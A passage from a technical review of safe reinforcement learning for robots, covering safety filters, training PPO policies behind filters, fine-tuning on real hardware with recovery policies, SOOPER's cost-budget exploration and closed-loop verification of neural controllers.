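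The manufacturer's model had the real robot's mass wrong by more than 8 kg, over 10% of the robot's weight. The researchers corrected part of this error by hand and used an observer to estimate the remaining forces from the robot's motion. They prove that if the predicted accelerations are wrong by at most e, a joint that starts within its speed limit can exceed it by at most e/λ. With an error of 5 rad/s² and λ = 10, the joint can exceed its limit by at most 0.5 rad/s. They suspect that the observer reacts too slowly when a foot hits the ground, which would help explain the remaining violations.

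The whole calculation took about 0.35 ms on a laptop processor, well within the 2.5 ms available in each control cycle.

### Learning a filter without a model

For some machines, no engineer can write down a good enough model or barrier function. Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *FAITH*, therefore learn the filter itself from trial and error. One network estimates the worst harm that will occur if the robot takes action a in state s and then acts as safely as possible:

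Q(s, a) = max( harm in s, lowest Q available in the next state )

The harm is above zero only when the robot breaks the rule, so an action is safe if Q is zero or less. Q is essentially the Hamilton-Jacobi value for a state and an action, in a form that a network can learn from recorded steps. A second network learns the smallest correction that makes the policy's action safe, without optimisation at run time. On two smaller tasks, using this network was 18 times faster than searching through about 1,000 sampled actions.

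If no action is safe, the same network moves towards the action with the least predicted harm. In tests on a simulated 29-joint humanoid, harm meant entering a protected region that represented a person. In the walking task, the unfiltered policy stayed out of the region in 80.4% of episodes. FAITH stayed out in 99.95%, or all but two of 4,096, and kept 97% of the reward.

When the robot was pushed at the start, FAITH stayed out of the region in 85.5% of episodes, only slightly more than the 84.5% for a simple barrier function that controlled just walking velocity. The unfiltered policy stayed out in 21.5%. FAITH also learned to fall away from the person after a hard push, which a filter limited to walking velocity can't do directly. In the episodes where every method failed, FAITH entered the region least deeply, but the difference was small compared with the variation between episodes.

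Zhang and colleagues demonstrated the controller on a real Unitree G1 humanoid but reported no failure rates from those trials. They state that the controller has no formal guarantee because of learning errors.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues also avoid a model, but they limit expected cost. Their shield gives each state a risk budget. If the policy's actions would exceed the budget on average, the shield mixes in the action that a learned cost critic rates safest, just often enough to return to the budget. They prove a bound on the expected cost, but it depends on the critic's accuracy, and an accurate critic is hard to learn for events as rare as the quadruped's falls.

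### How filters fail

The filter can fail when its model of the cart is wrong. Suppose the cart's brakes are worn and slow it by only 1.2 m/s², after a delay of 0.1 s. From 1.5 m/s, it needs 1.09 m to stop: 0.15 m before the brakes respond and 0.94 m while braking. The filter classed the cart as safe 1 m from the wall, but even if it braked immediately, it would hit the wall at about 0.5 m/s. If the filter braked only at its calculated stopping distance of 0.56 m, the cart would hit at 1.1 m/s.

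Any of the model-based designs would make this mistake if its model assumed that the brakes could deliver 2 m/s² without delay. Designing the filter for the weakest brakes and longest delay expected fixes the problem, but it lowers the highest speed allowed at 1 m from the wall from 2 to 1.43 m/s.

Errors in the estimated state can cause similar failures. Even with perfect brakes, a cart whose sensor overestimates the distance to the wall by 10 cm brakes too late and hits the wall at 0.6 m/s. The H1's filter estimates the speed of the robot's body by assuming that its feet don't slip, so the estimate is least reliable on slippery ground. On the G1, the laser scanner updates ten times a second and the controller runs fifty times a second, so the position of an obstacle can be a tenth of a second out of date. An engineer can add a margin for errors like these, but no margin helps if the sensors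 miss the obstacle.

Sometimes the filter has no acceptable action, because a shove has pushed the machine out of the safe set or because the rules conflict. On simulated rough ground, the H1's quadratic program was infeasible at a rate of about 5% in one version and 11% in the other. Muraccioli and colleagues tried two fallbacks, damping the joints and returning to the policy's own commands with capped torques, and found no significant difference in how long the robot lasted. Könighofer and colleagues suggest a predefined action such as braking or landing. A cart can brake, but a legged robot that stops mid-stride may fall, so the fallback needs its own tests.

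Finally, the rule may leave out the hazard that matters. In simulated tests with aggressive speed commands, the H1's policy alone broke a joint limit or collided with itself in every episode, after a median of 2.6 seconds. With the filter matching torques, it did neither and lasted 3.1 seconds, but every episode ended in a fall, which the filter's limits did not cover. FAITH's rule also permits falls, because it is meant to protect people nearby.

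Therefore, neither filter would meet the quadruped owner's requirement. A filter against falls would have to identify the walking states the robot can recover from, including after a shove. An engineer could learn the set of these states as FAITH does, but only tests would provide evidence of the resulting fall rate.

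## Training with the safety filter switched on

A filter can protect any policy, but a policy trained without one may perform badly once one is added. Walter, Markgraf and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Analytic Gradients in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, warn that such a policy may depend on actions the filter forbids and may never have learned an alternative. The filter can also create new points where the system gets stuck. If a robot's goal lies behind a pillar, the policy may keep commanding it forward while the filter keeps cancelling the command, leaving the robot stuck at the pillar. Chen, Mestres and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters*, removed some of these sticking points in simulation by tuning a linear controller and its filter together. For a neural policy, the usual remedy is to train with the filter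 on.

### Filter in the environment or in the policy

Write F(s, a) for the action the machine executes when the policy proposes a in state s. An engineer can treat F as part of the environment. The probability of a recorded run is then the probability of its starting state multiplied, at every step, by

π(a | s) × P(next state | s, F(s, a))

Only π depends on the policy's parameters. When we take the logarithm of the whole product and differentiate it, the terms containing the filter vanish, which leaves the ordinary policy gradient:

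average of [A(s, a) × ∇ ln π(a | s)]

Here a is the proposed action, and A(s, a) measures the result of proposing it, including any correction the filter makes. The engineer doesn't need to differentiate the filter or change the learning algorithm.

Alternatively, the engineer can treat the filter as the last layer of the policy, so that the policy's action is F(s, a) and the environment does not include the filter. A random policy then has no ordinary probability density, because the filter moves every proposal beyond a limit exactly onto that limit. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) uses an earlier result that ∇ ln π(a | s) for the proposed action still gives an unbiased gradient, provided the advantage is computed for the executed action.

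The usual advantage estimates are built from reward + γV(next state) − V(current state). This expression doesn't include the action, so the estimates are the same in both views, and Markgraf and colleagues prove that the updates are all the same too. Their proof covers plain actor-critic methods but not PPO. PPO estimates advantages in the same way, so the two views should also agree there if its probability ratios use the proposed action.

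The views differ for methods such as TD3, whose policy outputs a single action without noise. These methods follow the slope of a critic Q that takes the action as an input. With the filter in the policy, the chain rule adds a factor:

∇Q(s, F(s, a)) × (derivative of F with respect to a) × (derivative of a with respect to θ)

With the filter in the environment, the middle factor is absent and the critic has to learn the filter's effect from data.

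### Which action to store

PPO must store the action the policy proposed. Suppose the filter caps the cart's acceleration at 1 m/s², and the policy draws proposals from a normal distribution with mean 2 and standard deviation 1. About 84% of proposals exceed the cap. The reward is the negative of the executed acceleration, so training should lower the mean. The average gradient with respect to the mean, shown in the table, should therefore be negative.

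| | Proposed action stored | Executed action stored |
|---|---|---|
| Exact critic | −0.16 | −0.07 |
| Critic's prediction 0.1 too high | −0.16 | +0.04 |

When the computer stores the actions the policy proposes, a constant error in the critic cancels out of the gradient, because proposals fall above and below the policy's mean equally often. If it stores the executed actions instead, the same error biases the gradient, because those actions fall mostly below the mean. In this case the bias is large enough to make the cart accelerate harder.

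PPO's probability ratios are also wrong if the program stores the executed action. If the mean moves from 2 to 2.2, the share of steps executed at the cap of 1 rises from 84% to 88%, so the correct ratio is 1.05. The program would calculate 0.80 instead, because the normal density at 1 falls.

Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether to store the executed action, using five learning algorithms on a simulated drone that moves in a vertical plane. Storing it helped on average when the filter chose the nearest safe action. It hurt when the filter substituted an unrelated safe action, which was especially clear with PPO. They recommend storing executed actions only with off-policy methods, which can learn from actions that the current policy didn't choose.

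The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) advises training the critic on the executed action. This advice makes sense for a critic that takes an action as input, as in many off-policy methods. PPO's critic takes only the state, so the advice leaves open which action PPO's policy update should use.

### Action aliasing

In the cart example, proposals of 1.1, 2 and 5 m/s² all lead to an acceleration of 1 m/s² and the same reward. Markgraf and colleagues call this action aliasing. The data don't show that 1.1 was closer to a good action than 5.

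If a policy without noise proposes 2, which is beyond the cap, a small change in the proposal doesn't change the action taken, so the exact gradient is zero and learning stops. If the filter is part of the policy, the derivative of F is zero there, so no gradient reaches the policy, however accurate the critic is. If the filter is part of the environment, the critic should be flat beyond the cap, but a network's approximation is rarely perfectly flat, and the remaining slope sometimes moves the policy's proposals back toward the cap.

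A noisy policy learns from the proposals that fall below the cap. When the policy's mean is 2, this gives the gradient of −0.16 in the table, compared with −1 without a filter. When the mean is 5, only about one proposal in 32,000 falls below the cap, so a batch of 98,304 steps would contain about three that the policy can learn from.

On machines with several motors, a filter that picks the nearest safe action loses only part of the information in the proposed action. It discards how far the proposal went beyond the limit but keeps the part that runs along it. More information is lost at a corner where several limits meet.

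### Penalties for corrections

The most common remedy is to subtract a penalty from the reward:

w × (a − F(s, a))²

With w = 1, the penalty is 16 for a proposal of 5 and 0.01 for a proposal of 1.1, so the policy can now learn to distinguish them. The critic also learns to predict later penalties, which steers the policy away from states where the filter will soon have to act. In Krasowski and colleagues' tests, penalizing the policy whenever the filter acted gave the highest reward and the fewest interventions, and beat the average of the unfiltered methods.

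When the filter is part of a policy without noise, a reward penalty can't fix the zero derivative, so engineers add the squared correction directly to the policy's loss. This term pulls a proposed action back to the edge of the safe set but never further in. Markgraf and colleagues propose a second critic that predicts the discounted sum of future penalties for each proposed action. This critic can move the policy into the interior of the set.

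They compared these options on four simulated tasks: balancing a pendulum, stabilising a quadrotor, managing a building's energy use, and steering a point around obstacles. With TD3 and no remedy, putting the filter in the environment gave clearly better results than putting it in the policy on every task except the pendulum, where the results were close. Several runs with the filter in the policy failed to converge.

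With the remedies, at least one version of the filter-in-policy method always matched or beat the penalised environment version. The second critic did better on three tasks, and the direct loss did better on the obstacle task, where the best action is often at the edge of the safe set. But these methods took 3 to 12 times as long to compute, which is a large increase for a gain that PPO users wouldn't see.

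The penalty weight needs tuning. Markgraf and colleagues tried four weights and compared the methods using the best weight for each, so an engineer who tries only one may get worse results. On the pendulum, large weights sharply reduced performance in the environment version. With A2C, a noisy-policy method similar to PPO, penalties helped on three tasks but slightly reduced the return on the obstacle task.

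### Effects on performance, data and violations

Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, trained PPO to fly a simulated Crazyflie, a small quadrotor, around a figure of eight that extended slightly beyond the quadrotor's position limits. They filtered actions, penalised the filter's corrections, and restarted any episode whose starting state the filter could not certify. The maximum return was 250.

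| Training | Return with filter | Return without filter | Training steps in violation | Time per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 200 | 222 | 82.8% | 2.3 ms |
| No filter, best penalty for violations | 210 | 222 | 67.0% | 2.8 ms |
| Filter, correction weight 1 | 214 | 31 | 0.22% | 11.6 ms |
| Filter, correction weight 10 | 211 | 211 | 0.22% | 13.5 ms |
| Filter, correction weight 100 | 202 | 202 | 0.22% | 12.6 ms |

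Filtering nearly eliminated violations during training. The remaining violations occurred because the researchers had softened the limits so that the filter could always find a solution. Return was slightly higher with filtering, at 214 compared with 210, with a spread of about 14 in each case. Filtered training also produced smoother commands than training with neither a filter nor a penalty.

The fastest unfiltered setting needed 1.8 times as many steps as the fastest filtered one to pass a return of 200, but each filtered step took about five times as long. In a simulator, the filtered run would therefore have taken nearly three times as long overall. Using fewer steps matters more on a physical machine, where each step takes real time and causes wear.

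The researchers also trained policies in a more realistic simulator and flew each one five times on a real Crazyflie. With the filter on during flight, the policy trained with the filter scored 316, the one trained with a violation penalty scored 312, and the one trained with neither scored 264. The penalty alone therefore gave most of the improvement, although that policy broke the limits on 14% of its training steps, compared with 6% for the policy trained with the filter.

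### When filtering costs no performance

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that a perfect filter, although it forbids some actions, doesn't reduce the best achievable return below that of the best safe policy. A perfect filter executes only actions certain to keep the machine in its largest control-invariant set, and never changes an action that meets this condition.

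The best safe policy proposes only safe actions, which the filter does not change, so its return is the same with or without the filter. No policy can achieve a higher return with the filter on, because the policy and filter together always form a safe policy. A policy that comes within ε of the best filtered return is therefore also within ε of the best safe return, as long as the same filter stays on after training.

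The theorem also assumes that every episode starts in the safe set, that rewards are bounded, and that neither the machine's behaviour nor the filter changes over time. Under its assumptions, an algorithm guaranteed to converge on ordinary tasks of this kind will also converge on the filtered task. Neural PPO has no such guarantee even on ordinary tasks, and the theorem doesn't quantify how much action aliasing will slow learning.

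Most practical filters are also stricter than a perfect one. If the cart's filter is designed for worn brakes but the brakes are in good condition, training can't recover the lost speed. A perfect filter against falls could exist for the quadruped only if the strength of the shoves were limited.

Oh and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated car with two driving tasks from Safety Gymnasium. They used soft actor-critic, an off-policy method, with five random seeds. One filter simulated a learned fallback policy until the car stopped, and it allowed no violations while the task policy trained. The other relied on a neural network's estimate of safety and allowed some violations, though fewer than the unfiltered methods. Final returns with both filters matched or exceeded those of ordinary soft actor-critic and CPO. The car can always make itself safe by stopping, which makes it a much easier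 case than a walking robot. The violation count excludes any violations during the earlier training of the fallback policy.

Later work also trains and runs policies with the same filter. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) describes robot policies that learn to avoid needless overrides this way. In FAITH, the humanoid filter from the last section, Zhang and colleagues train the task policy with PPO behind the filter and put no safety term in the policy's reward. The filter learns from stored data that includes early failures, so that it doesn't forget them as the policy improves. FAITH's filter changes during training, so the theorem's assumption of a fixed filter doesn't hold.

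### Taking the filter away

A policy trained behind a filter can come to depend on it. In the Crazyflie table, removing the filter reduces the return from 214 to 31 at a correction weight of 1. A weight of 10 preserves the average return, but all the policies break the limits without the filter.

In *CBF-RL*, Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025) aimed to train policies that don't need a filter after training. During PPO training, a barrier filter corrects the commanded velocity, and an extra reward term penalises the policy for proposing velocities that break the barrier condition or differ from the corrected velocity. They first tested this on a simulated point robot that had to reach a goal among obstacles. The table shows success rates in 1,000 random layouts.

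| Training | Tested with filter | Tested without filter |
|---|---|---|
| Filter and barrier reward | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Barrier reward only | not tested | 91.9% |
| Neither | not tested | 51.4% |

When run without a filter, the robot did worse after training with only the filter than after training with neither the filter nor the barrier reward. Action aliasing may explain this. With the filter on, the policy loses no more reward for heading straight at an obstacle than for slightly brushing the safety limit, so it has little incentive to learn the difference. The barrier reward adds that incentive and accounts for nearly all of the success without a filter. Training with both had a clearer advantage over the reward alone when the robot's motion was noisy, with 91.7% success against 87.6%.

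Yang and colleagues then trained a Unitree G1 humanoid in simulation and ran it on hardware without a filter. It steered away from obstacles even when the operator's command would have caused a collision. It also climbed stairs with 30 cm risers, where a policy trained without the barrier terms caught its feet and stumbled. They left the filter out partly because noisy position estimates make a filter unreliable on a real humanoid.

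These demonstrations are impressive, but the paper gives no failure rate for the hardware runs, and its proof doesn't cover them. The theorem applies to a point that moves at exactly the velocity the filter allows, whereas on the humanoid a network commands 12 leg joints and nothing corrects a bad command. Cao and Borrelli (2026), in *Interleaved Projected Gradient Descent for Safe Imitation Learning*, state the general rule that the filter enforces safety on the corrected action, so the policy alone does not inherit the guarantee. Their method trains one simulated racing controller to imitate another and run without a filter. It cut the share of episodes with a violation from 15% to 1%, which is still ten times the failure rate the quadruped's owner would accept.

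An engineer who needs a guarantee should therefore penalise corrections during training and keep the filter on afterwards. The penalty makes corrections less frequent and limits the damage if the filter fails. If the machine has to run without a filter, the engineer has to establish its safety by verifying the network or measuring how often it fails.

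## Continuing to learn on the real machine

Engineers train most controllers in a simulator because trial and error takes little time or labor there. The training run in *Unleashing Infinite Motion* took about 68 days of robot time, which is 24 minutes each when split among 4,096 simulated robots. One real robot would need all 68 days, and somebody would have to pick it up after every fall.

PPO needs a lot of data from the robot because it discards each batch after one round of updates. Off-policy methods such as soft actor-critic reuse old data, and the survey *Physical AI* (2026) describes them as often preferable when robot time is costly. *What Matters for Simulation-to-Online Reinforcement Learning on Real Robots* (As, Tirumala et al., 2026) estimates that reusing data often cuts the amount needed about tenfold.

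### When hardware training is worth the risk

Training on the real machine makes sense when the simulator has an important error that is hard to correct. The robot arm that As and colleagues trained in simulation could find and approach a real cube but often failed to grasp it, mainly because the simulator modelled contact and camera images badly. After about ten minutes of training on the real arm, it almost always grasped the cube.

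Another good reason to continue learning on the real machine is that the machine has changed. In *SHOES*, Tsuruhara, Chen and Kawaharazuka (2026) put shoes on a Unitree Go2 quadruped and commanded it to walk backwards at 0.30 m/s. Before further training, it walked at 0.15 m/s barefoot and 0.10 m/s in shoes. After 30,000 steps of PPO on the robot, it reached 0.25 m/s in shoes. This was faster than its original barefoot speed, so the training also corrected an error that the shoes hadn't caused.

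Both faults showed up in almost every attempt, so a short run contained plenty of information about them. But with a fall rate near 1 in 1,000, a run of 30,000 steps will usually contain no falls to learn from. At 50 commands a second, it lasts ten minutes, or 30 of the quadruped's episodes. An owner who only wants fewer rare falls would do better to go back to the simulator.

### How an update can spoil a working policy

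As and colleagues found that careless fine-tuning can destroy a policy that already works. The critic learned its predictions from simulated physics, so some of them are wrong on the real machine. The policy update then favours actions that the critic overrates. Those actions take the machine into states where the critic had even less training data, and its errors grow.

Their analysis limits the resulting error in each policy update to a multiple of

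α × qᴹ × e

where α is the policy's step size, e is the critic's error, q is the fraction of that error left after one critic update, and M is the number of critic updates before each policy update. If q is 0.95, one critic update leaves 95% of the error and 20 leave 36%. On all three of their robots, training worked with 20 critic updates per policy update and a smaller policy step size, and failed with one critic update per policy update and equal step sizes. On a quadruped and a race car, it also helped to run the starting policy for five episodes before changing anything.

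These experiments used soft actor-critic, but PPO's advantage estimates also depend on a critic. Training only the critic for the first few batches on hardware is therefore sensible.

### A procedure for training on hardware

The starting policy should first pass tests on the machine itself with exploration noise on, because it will run with that noise while it learns. Good results in simulation are not enough. In experiments by As and colleagues, a quadruped policy trained on 128 randomised simulated robots did about as well in simulation as one trained on 8,192, but on the real robot it was less stable and earned much less reward.

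The machine also needs a fallback, such as a safety filter or a recovery controller, and a way to stop that bypasses the learning software. On the Go2, a button on the wireless controller put the motors into a damping mode regardless of what the policy was doing. Tsuruhara and colleagues also kept the robot in its workspace by generating velocity commands that always pointed towards a target inside a 3 m by 2 m box. This helps prevent collisions with the walls, but the robot can still fall over.

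Exploration noise should have a cap. If the standard deviation is halved, a draw four standard deviations from the mean is only as far from it as a two-standard-deviation draw was before. The mean can also move only half as far under a given KL limit, because KL divergence measures the mean's shift relative to the standard deviation. Less noise also slows learning. Engineers should also be cautious about using an entropy bonus, a common addition to PPO's objective that rewards randomness.

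Policy updates should be smaller on the real machine than in simulation. Tsuruhara and colleagues used a clipping range of 0.1, a KL target of 0.005 and three passes over each batch of 256 time steps (about five seconds of walking). They froze the original network of about 190,000 parameters and trained only 5,560 new ones, which rescale the signals in its last hidden layer and adjust the final commands. The new parameters had no effect at first, so training began with the original policy's mean commands.

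This run's 117 small updates could together move every joint's mean by about 3.4 standard deviations if they all went in the same direction. The KL check on held-out states should therefore compare each new policy with the original policy as well as the previous one.

Stopping rules should be written down before training starts. A quadruped that meets its owner's limit has only a 3% chance of falling in 30 episodes, so a single fall is a good reason to stop, restore the last tested policy and look for the cause. Other good triggers are a rising number of fallback interventions, a large KL divergence from the original policy, and overheating motors.

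Finally, something has to stand the machine up again after a fall. Tsuruhara and colleagues relied on an operator and say that their method is not yet practical for footwear that causes frequent falls. In simulation, they tried four kinds of awkward footwear, including skates and raised wooden sandals. The original policy's fall rate with these averaged 55%, so training on hardware would have started with falls in about half of episodes. Adaptation reduced the rate to 6%, which is still 60 times the rate the quadruped's owner allows.

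The run on the real robot, in flat shoes, needed no emergency intervention and caused no damage. This is encouraging, but a policy that falls in one episode out of 20 would have a 21% chance of completing 30 episodes without a fall.

### A robot arm as a safety harness

In *Robot Trains Robot*, Hu, Shi and colleagues (2025) automated the resets. They hung a 3.4 kg humanoid from a robot arm by elastic ropes and trained it with PPO to walk on a treadmill. If the humanoid tilted too far or pulled too hard on the ropes, the system stopped and the arm lifted it back into position. Twenty minutes of training doubled its walking speed.

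With the support arm held high, reward rose quickly in training but collapsed when the arm was lower, because the policy had come to rely on the support. With the arm low from the start, the robot fell often and learned slowly. Lowering the arm gradually, by 2 cm over 50,000 steps, gave the best results.

Hu and colleagues also compared ways to update the policy. Training the whole network went well at first but quickly collapsed, while training only a short list of numbers that describes the robot's physics was stable. They made 20 passes over each batch with a clipping range of 0.2. So many passes can produce very large updates, which may have contributed to the collapse. They don't report how many times the robot fell, and it was still attached to the arm when they evaluated it.

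### SLowRL: a small correction and a recovery policy

Daneshmand, Omar and colleagues (2026), in *SLowRL*, used PPO to fine-tune a Go2 for trotting and jumping. They froze each layer's weight matrix W₀ and added a trainable correction:

output = W₀x + BAx

Here x is the layer's input, A is a matrix with one row and B is a matrix with one column. A computes a weighted sum of the inputs, and B multiplies that sum by one weight per output to give a rank-1 correction, which is added to the layer's output. In a layer with 256 inputs and 512 outputs, the correction has 768 adjustable numbers, compared with 131,072 in the full matrix. B starts at zero, so training begins with the original policy unchanged. Corrections of rank 2, 4 and 8 learned more slowly and ended up no better.

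A rank-1 correction restricts which changes are possible but not how large they can be. Daneshmand and colleagues describe the correction as an intrinsic safety filter, but the case for its safety depends on experiments.

The second component is a recovery policy, a network trained in simulation to return the robot to a safe standing posture under varied masses, friction and pushes. It takes over when the robot is about to leave a safe region, for example by tilting too far. The researchers set the region's boundaries by hand because boundaries learned in simulation often didn't match the real robot.

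SLowRL's recovery policy has been tested but not proven to work. Unlike the backup policies described earlier, it comes with no check that it will succeed from the current state, so the robot may cross the boundary in a state from which the policy cannot save it.

The table shows the average number of failures during fine-tuning over four random seeds. Failures include falls, collisions and joint-limit violations.

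| Method | Trotting | Jumping |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning, no recovery policy | 14.25 | 69 |
| Full fine-tuning with recovery policy | 7.5 | 17.5 |
| SLowRL | 0 | 2 |

The recovery policy alone cut failures by about half for trotting and three quarters for jumping, and adding the rank-1 correction removed most of the rest. The comparison doesn't include the correction without a recovery policy, so it doesn't show how safe the correction is by itself.

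These counts probably come from simulation. The paper doesn't say so directly, but it mentions them again when discussing transfer between simulators, and its only learning curves for trotting are simulated. The headline 46.5% reduction in training time also comes from simulation and is the average of 38% for trotting and 55% for jumping.

The text and the table also disagree. For jumping with full fine-tuning and the recovery policy, the text gives 27 failures and the table gives 17.5. Without the recovery policy, the text has an unfilled "x" where the table has 69. The text also reports no failures in any SLowRL run, but the table gives an average of 2 for jumping. The methods rank the same either way, but these figures are not reliable enough to estimate a real robot's failure rate.

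On the real Go2, an hour of SLowRL training raised the average reward for jumping from −19 to −7, while full fine-tuning with the recovery policy levelled off near −15. The paper does not give a separate failure count for these runs.

### Learning from data that includes recoveries

A recovery policy creates a problem for PPO, because some of the recorded actions are no longer the learning policy's own. Treating them as its own biases the update. Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues (2026), in *SafeExplorer*, prove that a simple change removes this bias from the basic policy gradient:

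average of [(sum of ∇ ln π(a | s) over steps where the policy was in control) × return of the whole run]

As with a filter in the environment, the recovery controller's terms vanish from the derivative, so the recovery steps drop out of the sum. Their rewards still count towards the return. The gradient is therefore for the performance of the learned policy and the recovery controller together, and the recovery controller should stay on after training.

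In simulation, with ten seeds per robot, the full method caused 21 times fewer training falls than PPO on a Unitree Go1, 43 times fewer on an ant and about 255 times fewer on a cheetah. It matched or exceeded PPO's final reward on all three. These counts exclude any falls during development of the recovery controllers.

On the ant, 8.7% of recoveries ended in a fall. If the quadruped's recovery controller failed that often, the robot would have to use it at most once in 87 episodes to meet the owner's limit.

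### SOOPER: trying new actions within a cost budget

Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, present a method with a proof of safety throughout training. Their algorithm, SOOPER, starts with a prior policy, which is cautious and already meets the cost limit, and with a model of the machine that it improves after every episode. Before each action, it estimates what would happen if the machine took that action and then followed the prior policy:

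Q(s, a) = E[ (c₀ + λu₀) + γ(c₁ + λu₁) + γ²(c₂ + λu₂) + … ]

Here c is the predicted cost at each step, u is the model's uncertainty about the next state, and λ is a weight. The uncertainty term makes the estimate pessimistic, so that an unfamiliar action looks expensive even if the model predicts no harm. At step t, SOOPER allows the new policy's action if

discounted cost so far + γᵗQ(sₜ, aₜ) < d

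and otherwise switches to the prior policy. For example, ignoring discounting, suppose that the limit is 5, the cost so far is 2, and the model predicts a further cost of 1.5. An uncertainty charge of 1 gives a total of 4.5, so the action is allowed. A charge of 2 gives 5.5, so the prior policy takes over.

The proof shows step by step that a safe way to finish the episode is always available. At the start, the prior policy can run the whole episode within the limit. Whenever an action passes the test, the machine can take it and then hand over to the prior policy, still within the limit in expectation. The proof also requires that once the prior policy takes over, it keeps control until the episode ends, which the switching formula alone doesn't make clear.

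The theorem states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the expected discounted cost stays within d in every training episode. This is the probability that the model's uncertainty estimates are right. Even when they are, the theorem limits only the expected cost, so the cost of a single episode can exceed d.

Discounting also makes this test too lenient at later steps. With γ = 0.99, a limit of 0.001 and an uncertainty charge of zero, the test at step 500 allows an action with a 15% estimated risk of a fall. From step 688 onwards, it allows even a certain fall. The remedy is again a cost discount factor much closer to 1.

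### What SOOPER's theorem assumes

The most important assumption is that a safe prior policy is available. This policy must meet the cost limit under every version of the physics that the initial model allows, and the real machine's physics must be among them. If the prior policy comes from a simulator, there must be a known limit on how wrong the simulator can be.

The theorem also assumes that the dynamics, reward and cost change smoothly, at rates no greater than known constants, and that the overall complexity of the dynamics has a known bound. The quadruped violates the smoothness assumption, because its cost jumps from 0 to 1 when it falls and the forces on its legs change abruptly when a foot lands. Random disturbances must be independent from step to step and follow a normal distribution, although Wendl and colleagues say they could relax the last condition somewhat.

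Finally, the model must be calibrated, meaning that the true next state, apart from random noise, lies within the model's margin of error for every state and action. In practice, SOOPER trains several neural networks and uses their disagreement to estimate this margin. But networks trained on the same data can agree and all be wrong, especially in states the machine has never visited.

The weight in the proof is also very large:

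λ = C × γ/(1 − γ) × (1 + √n) × β/σ

C is an upper bound on the cost of a single step, n is the number of state variables, β scales the model's margin of error, and σ is the standard deviation of the random noise. With C = 1, γ = 0.99, n = 24, β = 1 and σ = 0.01, λ is about 58,000. The quadruped's limit of 0.001 would then require an average uncertainty below about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰. No realistic model has uncertainty that low, so the prior policy would take over at the first step. A smaller λ would let the robot learn, but the theorem would no longer apply.

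### SOOPER on a real car

Wendl and colleagues tested SOOPER on a remote-controlled race car that had to reach a goal behind three tyres without hitting them. The controller sent 60 commands a second, and both the motors and position measurements had delays. The prior policy came from a physics simulator. Over five seeds, the final policies achieved about twice the prior policy's reward, and the average measured cost stayed within the limit throughout training.

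This is good evidence that the approach can work on a fast machine. It is weaker evidence about PPO, because SOOPER trains its policy mostly on runs generated by the learned model. Simulated runs end when the switching rule would switch to the prior policy, and the training objective adds a bonus for visiting uncertain states. Data from those states make the model more certain, so the rule allows more actions in later episodes. The safety theorem doesn't depend on how the new policy was trained, so an engineer could use the same rule with a PPO policy, but would still need the learned model.

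In later work from the same group, *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) replace the uncertainty penalty with a requirement that the policy meet the limit in each of a finite set of plausible models. They prove safety throughout learning with high probability, under regularity conditions, and report safe learning on real robots.

### Why safe exploration needs prior knowledge

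Suppose a robot has two possible first actions and no information about either. In one possible world the first action breaks the robot, and in another the second does. Before the robot has acted, no data can tell these worlds apart, so any rule for choosing risks breaking it in at least one of them. Doing nothing can also be unsafe, since a drone that does nothing falls. A guarantee is possible only if somebody can rule out one of the worlds in advance. Accordingly, without prior knowledge of the dynamics, SafeExplorer aims to make falls rare and does not guarantee that they won't happen.

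Prior knowledge also determines how far the machine can safely go beyond what it has tried. For example, if the cart from the section on filters starts braking 0.5 m from a wall at 1 m/s, it stops in 0.25 m, with 0.25 m to spare. If the engineer knows that stopping distance grows by at most 1 m for each extra 1 m/s, the cart can safely try 1.25 m/s. It then stops in 0.39 m, with 0.11 m to spare, so it can try 1.36 m/s next. Repeating this step brings the cart closer to the true limit of 1.41 m/s.

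If the engineer wrongly believes that stopping distance grows by at most 0.25 m for each extra 1 m/s, the next trial will be at 2 m/s, and the cart will need 1 m to stop and will hit the wall. The first trial couldn't have revealed the mistake, because a measurement at one speed doesn't show how quickly stopping distance grows at higher speeds.

The necessary knowledge can come from several places, each with its own weakness:

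| Source | What it can provide | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator | Starting policy, recovery policy | It omits an effect that matters on the machine |
| Recorded data | Model, cautious prior policy | The machine reaches states missing from the data |
| Physical laws and measurements | Braking limits, smoothness constants | A part wears out or a contact changes abruptly |
| Engineer's judgement | Safe region, cost function, speed cap | Nobody thought of the hazard |
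| Harness or support arm | Protection from a known range of falls | The fall is harder than the equipment can absorb |

Learning from recorded data does not necessarily avoid dangerous experiments, because an earlier controller had to collect the data. In one simulated test, Wendl and colleagues trained SOOPER's prior policy entirely on two million recorded steps, and SOOPER then learned online within the cost limit. A full count of the failures involved in that learning would include any that occurred while the earlier controller collected those steps.

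## Proving that a trained controller stays safe

After training, the network is a fixed formula, so an engineer can try to prove how it will behave from every starting state in a given range. Even a million test runs can miss a starting state that leads to failure. A proof covers the whole range, but it applies to a mathematical model of the machine and may not hold for the real machine if the model is inaccurate.

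The easiest proofs concern a single decision. They might show, for example, that no sensor reading in the normal range makes the network command more than a set torque. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) rates the tools for such proofs as the most mature. It also warns that a policy can pass such a check at every step and still cause an accident, because errors compound over a run. A proof that the quadruped doesn't fall has to cover the closed loop, in which the network moves the robot and then reacts to where the robot ends up.

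### Calculating every state the machine could reach

Suppose a cart is x metres to the right of its target, and a network with two neurons sets its velocity u every half second:

u = 1 − ReLU(x + 1) + ReLU(x − 1)

ReLU, a common type of neuron, returns its input if the input is positive and zero otherwise. Within 1 m of the target, this network commands a velocity of −x. Farther out, it sends the cart back toward the target at 1 m/s.

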